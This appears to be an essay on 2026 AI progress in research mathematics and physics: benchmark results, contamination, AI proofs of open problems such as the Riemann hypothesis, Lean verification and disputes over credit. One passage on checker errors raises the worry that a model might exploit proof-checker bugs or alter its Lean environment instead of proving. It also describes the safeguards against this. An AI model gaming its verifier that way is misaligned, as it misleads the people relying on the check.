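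Even correct proofs often had problems with citations and writing. In June, referees noticed that AI systems explained routine steps in great detail and then passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the result they needed. Citations had improved by October, but reviewers still found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition. These faults make a proof harder to check or build on, even when the theorem is true.

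*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) objects that First Proof is too small and too dependent on human graders for fast, rigorous evaluation. Its size is a weakness because, even if the ten problems were a random sample, a system with a true success rate of 61% would have a 5% chance of solving at least nine. The problems also change each time, so part of the rise since June could be luck. Human grading is easier to defend, because without it the organisers could not have assessed novelty or noticed the uncredited borrowing from Schwartz.

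### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a physics test from October, has five times as many questions and needs no referees. The team asked specialists for the hardest problems they could provide whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. Some contributors used results from their notes, but more often they changed a calculation from a recent paper enough to give a new answer. The team did not discard problems just because AI could solve them, so the scores are not distorted by keeping only questions that models fail.

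One problem is to find the Page time of a black string, a quantity from research on how black holes release information. A published paper covers a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care at the points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have taken several days before modern AI. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

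Each model ran once with web search and once without, and could write and run programs both times. The team graded only the final answers.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
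| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

The last cost is based on list prices, and the team actually paid less through a subscription.

Astra failed only one problem, which no model solved. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution depended on a slightly loose reading of the question.

At first the team thought Astra had got several other problems wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The experts were specialists working in their own fields, so this is some of the best evidence that a model can be more accurate than the person who set the question. This check would not have revealed a mistake that Astra and an expert shared.

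The small difference between the two columns of scores suggests that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. Some problems use notation that a person could not understand without looking up an earlier paper, yet models solved them without web access. As with Schwartz's problem, the answer was new but the method had often already been published. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, so they cannot rule out that answers leaked.

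Astra scored 98% on Chandra and colleagues' problems but 72% on the shortened version of CritPt. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are more advanced on average, and they note recent evidence of inaccurate grading in some physics tests. The shortened CritPt leaves out the easiest questions, which explains part of the gap, and the tools available to the models may explain some of the rest.

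### FrontierMath and who had seen it

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a larger set of mathematics problems, most of them private, whose answers are checked automatically. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, so unlike those in First Proof, not all of them came out of research. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 has 43 harder ones. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

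These figures date from after a revision in June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Digital Applied (2026) counts 135 corrections and 12 removals, and reports that all models' scores rose afterwards, which suggests that the old version had marked many right answers wrong. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists one such problem, which GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved.

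By June the best models were scoring about 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it missed about one problem.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI holds back. Before the revision, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on this material. It also said it should have insisted on being open with the contributing mathematicians.

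Epoch AI can check for an unfair advantage by comparing scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on those held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second on Tiers 1 to 3. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and together they give little reason to suspect that access to the solutions raised the scores.

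Access could matter even less to Astra's result. Epoch AI originally held back 20 Tier 4 problems and the revision removed seven from the tier, so at least 13 should remain. If the 98% covers the whole tier, Astra must have solved at least a dozen problems that OpenAI had not seen. Comparisons with rival models need more caution. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78%.

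### What a near-perfect score would establish

Specialists have a perfect record on these tests because they contribute only problems they have solved. Suppose a mathematician tries ten problems in a year, solves three and submits those three. One model might solve only those three, while another might solve those three and five more. Both would get full marks. The test would show that both models can solve problems the mathematician solved, but not whether either can solve problems the mathematician couldn't.

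Matching every contributor would still be remarkable, and as with Humanity's Last Exam, no individual has the breadth to do it. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their problems. But a system that solved them all could be weaker than a leading specialist on the problems that specialist has not yet solved, which take up most of the specialist's time.

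The systems are very likely faster than people too, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. ProofCouncil had 24 hours for ten problems, some of which had taken people weeks. But those people usually had to find the question first, and did not know that a proof of a few pages existed. Nobody has given a group of specialists the same written problems and the same deadline.

Chandra and colleagues go further and suggest that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The errors Astra exposed partly support this. However, contributors may check a test answer less carefully than a result they plan to publish, and the team does not say how many errors there were. In a fairer comparison, specialists in the same field would try one another's problems with the same tools, and their first answers would be scored as strictly as the model's.

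Near-perfect totals can also come from allowing many attempts and counting a question as solved if any of them succeeds. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) reports on 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. After one attempt by each of five models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced that to 16, and three runs with two models that reason for longer reduced it to two. The organisers could recognise a correct answer among dozens of wrong ones because they already had it, but a researcher with an unsolved problem would need another way to tell which attempt was right.

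A question can show whether a model surpasses the person who wrote it only if that person has not fully answered it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consist of questions that were unsolved when the organisers chose them.

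## Problems that no human had solved

Nobody has an answer key for an open problem. Whoever first solves one has done something that everyone else who worked on it could not, and no exam score can show that. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of all.

An AI's solution to an open problem is stronger evidence if generations of specialists had tried and failed to solve it. Some problems are open only because hardly anyone has worked on them.

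### Early successes on Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of questions, many of them about whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some of the problems are central to whole fields, while others drew little attention and turned out to need only modest effort.

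Some of the first apparent AI solutions were not new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

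On 4 January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. They still contributed to the result by writing prompts that made problems sound easier, because they had noticed that the model made little progress when told the answer was unknown. Price also gave each attempted solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the argument seemed to work.

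In January a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. It solved four, and for nine others it found old solutions that people had forgotten, so most of its successes were literature searches. In May another DeepMind team announced that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom wrote with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, reports that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously solved four of the seven.

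The unit distance problem was much more important. It asks how many pairs, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this question. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

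People improved on the model's result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The model found the first counterexample, but mathematicians could take the idea further once they had seen it.

Claude Fable 5 discovered a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented it on 19 July. The conjecture says that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a simple test, another polynomial one can undo it. In August OpenAI reported ten more results, three of them on Erdős problems.

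### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

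The October release was much larger and seems to have needed much less computing power per problem. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by the Pro version of ChatGPT. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than searching for exceptions.

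One of those papers made progress toward the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than x^(1/2). OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of about x^(7/8). If x is 10^24, the new limit allows an error of around 10^21, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10^12. Even so, nobody had previously proved any limit of this form with a power below 1. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have needed far more than three hours.

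Another paper concerns equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions.

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is about problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

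On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI system had found. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together. With n true-or-false variables there are 2^n combinations, and most computer scientists thought that even the best algorithm would need exponential time in the worst case. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though it may still be too slow to be practical. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's own refutation on 16 October with no human input.

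#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and identified the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps. "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. The timeline in the announcement runs from one of OpenAI's results on 6 October to 16 November, so the two finished in about six weeks.

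On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can break down without any outside force. Terence Tao (2026) describes the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…*. Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture…* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

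### How often AI succeeds

A single solution shows that an AI system can solve that problem, but not how often it would solve others. Tao made this point in a 2026 lecture, which *FrontierMath Erdős* summarises. He said that developers announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose their costs or how much people helped.

OpenAI's August results show how much this can matter. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster on Mastodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%.

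OpenAI was more open in October. It tried about 4,000 problems, as Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports. By the company's classification, 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. This gives two success rates:

- **Any reported result:** 372 / 4,000 = 9.3%
- **Full solutions:** 0.63 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9%

The model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A developer can raise a success rate by choosing easier problems, so the rate means little without the list of problems.

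They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 on average. That is probably less than a mathematician's salary for the months a hard problem can take, though it doesn't include the time someone must spend reading the proof.

#### A fixed list of 68 problems

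*FrontierMath Erdős* measures a success rate under controlled conditions. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a formal proof or disproof in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

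In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It also solved a third, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% to 10%.

The over-budget solution settled a problem that Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best human construction had reduced it to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can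 be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

Epoch AI also tried the same problems repeatedly, with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problems | Complete attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
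| Problems 548 and 571 | 3 each | 1 each |
| 56 other problems | 172 in total | 0 |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, while repeated attempts at most of the others failed. Spending more money helped in a few cases between these extremes. A score of 3% therefore doesn't mean that Astra had a 3% chance on each problem.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to the benchmark's page on *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI's October release supplied many of the solutions. The figure includes every solution by anyone at any cost, so it is not a score for any model. But it shows that another solver could solve a problem within two months of Astra failing on it repeatedly in August.

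These are the rates for the main attempts that covered a known or reported number of problems:

| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | New solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | About 500, by rumour | 10 | About 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, first *FrontierMath Erdős* run | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 5.9% |

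The table is a poor guide to the speed of progress because the lists differ so much. DeepMind's list included many obscure questions, while Bloom picked 68 of the hardest, so Astra's 3% is probably a greater achievement than the 2.5% above it.

### Benchmarks made of open questions

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions whose answers a program can check without a proof. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a rare pattern of symmetry known as M23. A computer can quickly test any candidate, but when the benchmark launched, nobody knew how to find one that worked. The benchmark started with 14 problems and later grew to 50.

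According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, the mathematicians who contribute problems estimate how hard each one is. They estimate that 2–4 people had seriously tried to solve some of the problems, and 50–100 had tried others. Their guesses of how long the most suitable mathematician would need for an even chance of success range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors admitted that these guesses might be no better than noise. Still, a rough estimate made in advance is more useful than one made after a model has solved the problem, because by then it is tempting to conclude that the problem was easy.

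Epoch AI also listed in advance several reasons to discount a solution. An existing paper might already contain most of the answer, a person might have supplied the main idea, or a company might have run a search so large that computing power replaced mathematical insight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the collection a "denominator" for AI's contributions, meaning a known set of problems against which to count the successes.

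Some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites an estimate of 10% to 40%, and in July Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably identify correct answers. The format also excludes most open problems, because they require a general proof rather than a single object that a program can test.

UQ, which Fan Nie and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere released in 2025, extends the idea beyond mathematics. It has 500 questions that people posted on Stack Exchange websites without getting an accepted answer, on subjects from computer science to history and science fiction. AI models screen the proposed answers, and people review those that pass. The best model at launch passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and reviewers confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

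That figure is old, and answering a UQ question is weaker evidence than proving a famous theorem. A question can go unanswered on a website because few experts saw it. The screening models can also approve a wrong answer, and no proof checker like Lean can verify an answer about history.

### What a computer check establishes

A computer checks a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), so people can trust a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge announced it without an ordinary paper, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

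The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before the proof existed.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
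3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several separately written proof checkers accepted the whole proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks on the first day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules that all passed and confirms that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check guards against a proof that assumes what it is supposed to prove.

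#### When the formal statement is wrong

The first of the four checks is the hardest to automate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless programmer might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false. Lean would accept it as meaningful, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because a model can then prove the easy one.

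An expert would notice the zero at once, but some statements are much longer. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Someone has to check that these definitions are correct before a proof that uses them can count as a proof of the conjecture.

Lean code can also prove less than its accompanying paper. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and finds that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a consequence from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Many of the October results had no formal proof at all. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results.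 By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

The wording of the original problem can also cause difficulty, because Erdős sometimes left a term ambiguous. For one problem about the density of a set of numbers, DeepMind's agent disproved the statement under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version remained open.

#### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers, like other programs, have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short burst of bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding errors in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen a model try this without being told to. The risk is much smaller when several independent checkers agree, and two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis come with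 formal proofs of their own reliability.

*FrontierMath Erdős* takes similar precautions. A program called Comparator receives only the source code the model writes and checks it in a software environment separate from the one where the model works. A model gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean, changing a definition in the problem or adding the conclusion as an axiom.

Such strict checking probably makes the models look weaker than they are. OpenAI's proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages, but Epoch AI notes that the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model on a $300 budget might find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it all in Lean.

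### Human help, credit and computing power

Lean shows whether a theorem is true, but not where the ideas came from, which is disputed for Navier–Stokes. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Live Science reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

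Outsiders would need more of OpenAI's records to tell whether the model got its main idea from people. If it did, finishing a proof that they had not yet finished is still impressive, but it is weaker evidence of discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case because Anthropic reports no human input to its model's core algorithm.

The Riemann hypothesis is an intermediate case. Alpöge, an expert, chose the approach, so the proof does not show that Claude could have found it from a one-line request. But experts had been trying approaches for more than 150 years without success. Alpöge says Claude did the most surprising work, so it would be strange to treat Claude as a mere calculator.

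The amount of computing also complicates the comparison with humans. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. It is more reasonable to compare that with the work of the whole field, which had also spent many years on the problem, than with the work of one mathematician. But a huge team is often unnecessary, since most of the October results came from one agent and a few hours of computing.

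The objection about selective reporting is also weaker for the most famous results. If a company tries thousands of obscure questions and announces ten successes, those ten may have been easy. But people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone solved it, and a developer cannot create that kind of evidence by picking its best results afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the challenge that people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they expected one around 2035.

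### What the solved problems establish

AI systems have surpassed every human on particular famous problems. They disproved the unit distance conjecture, proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which no human had done despite years or decades of work by able people. Neither contamination nor lenient grading can explain these results. The Riemann hypothesis result shows at least that a mathematician with an AI system can do what no mathematician could do without one.

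djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, makes a broader claim, that leading AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems in general. The evidence for this is good but less direct. A success rate of 3% or 6% may sound poor, but human mathematicians had solved none of the problems on these lists when the attempts began. The fairest comparison is with how many they would have solved in the same period. On Bloom's website, 111 problems of all levels changed from open to solved in the twenty months up to August 2025, and some of those changes only recorded old proofs. Solving 17 of his 68 hardest choices in about two months looks much faster. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries because there is no point once AI can do it.

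A faster rate of solving problems doesn't show that AI would beat people on every problem. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 problems were still unsolved, and a problem that neither people nor machines have solved doesn't show which of them is better. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is still open too. A mathematician might solve one of these first, and a single such case would refute the claim that AI outperforms every human on every open problem.

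The lists are also a narrow sample of problems. Erdős problems come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. Lean-based tests leave out questions that nobody can yet state formally, and FrontierMath: Open Problems leaves out problems whose answers a short program cannot check. Even in mathematics, people can check an answer without understanding it. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he did not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

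## Choosing questions and building theories

People posed all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that people also gave the systems the history of earlier work on each problem. Researchers have to decide what to ask, invent the concepts they need to ask it, and judge which answers are worth having. An AI system could prove every theorem people gave it and still be worse than a good professor at all three.

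Nobody has a scoring rule for good questions, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion, plus a few experiments in which judges compared research ideas without knowing where they came from.

### Theorems and understanding

The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematics produces understanding, and that theorems are only part of how it does so. His main example is one of his own best theorems, about structures called Garside categories. It took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper containing the theorem to a journal, but he used one of its definitions in another paper, which settled a well-known conjecture and made his reputation. Bessis considers the definitions the better work. If he is right, a count of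 solved conjectures greatly overstates how much of mathematics AI can do.

Frank quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians make a similar point, calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-produced answers could destroy fertile areas of research. Rumours of such answers already affect what researchers do. In September, a rumour that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

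Terence Tao holds the narrower view that some problems should count as solved only if the solution explains something. The Riemann hypothesis seems a natural example. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that almost nobody thought it was false, and that computers had already confirmed the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Learning only that it is true therefore adds little. The proof probably contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody has read it through to find them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is different because most experts believed it and the refutation showed they were wrong.

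Scott Aaronson values the results more highly, even without an explanation. The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the release day was surely one of the biggest in mathematical history, although people had understood hardly any of the proofs. One result answers a quantum computing question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most specialists expected.

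Aaronson also objects to people who keep changing what would impress them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. This is a fair complaint about anyone who used to treat famous proofs as the highest achievement of human thought and now says that only the choice of question counts. It is less fair to Bessis, who begins his essay with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Thurston died in 2012, so some mathematicians held this view long before language models could do arithmetic.

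Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. But nobody can definitely test whether a question is good, at least not quickly, so AI could still be mediocre at choosing questions even if Yudkowsky is right.

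### How original the proofs are

OpenAI seems to have proved its limit on the error in counting prime numbers, about x^(7/8), mostly by combining existing methods. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the result's originality as "nothing much", because the paper describes its contribution as making two known methods compatible. But combining known methods can evidently go further than specialists expect. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined anyone would prove such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

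Opinions of the unit distance proof are more mixed. Mark Sellke of OpenAI told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model's arrangement of points was "totally different" from the square grid behind Erdős's conjecture. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls the proof a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he adds that it also combined ideas already in the literature. His comments appear in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* article.

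The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture more plausibly contains a new construction. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing a short message as a much longer string so that someone can test it by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", different from both of the standard ones. She also found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

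Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which works in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Claude proposed imitating them with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, it suggested a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

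An even more relevant case came on 7 December, when Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory. Woit (2026) reports in *The Singularity* that Alpöge wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". If Claude came up with it, an AI system did the kind of work that Bessis considers hardest. But Alpöge's remark does not make clear whether he or Claude came up with the definition, and a day later Woit could not find it in any form he could read.

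#### What these opinions are worth

Most of these experts gave their opinions within days of a result, and several had a stake in it. Sellke works for OpenAI and Alpöge for Anthropic. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* notes that OpenAI solicited Tim Gowers's praise for the unit distance proof. Gowers also belongs to the advisory group that recommended the October release. Moshkovitz had no obvious reason to flatter the system, but she gave her opinion in texts to her husband, Aaronson, on the first night. All of the experts knew that a machine had written the proofs, which could have biased their opinions in either direction.

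Specialists are good judges of whether a construction is new to their field, but they find it much harder to judge whether people would have found it themselves, because nobody knows what another year of human work would have produced. These opinions also don't compare AI with people at choosing problems.

Expert opinion is more informative about how quickly the results have become important. In May the mathematician Daniel Litt called the unit distance proof the only interesting result that AI had produced on its own. By August the computer scientist Henry Yuen was writing, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), about a batch of AI results whose importance he felt "in my bones". One concerned a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Epoch AI collects such judgements more systematically by asking mathematicians, mainly its editorial board, to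 sort open problems into tiers of significance.

### Whether a model could find general relativity

To test whether AI can build theories, Demis Hassabis suggested in February 2026 training a language model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and very few measurements pointed to it when Einstein began.

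Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he distinguishes between three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deduction** works out what follows from given premises.
- **Induction** finds a general pattern in many examples.
- **Abduction** proposes a new explanation for something puzzling.

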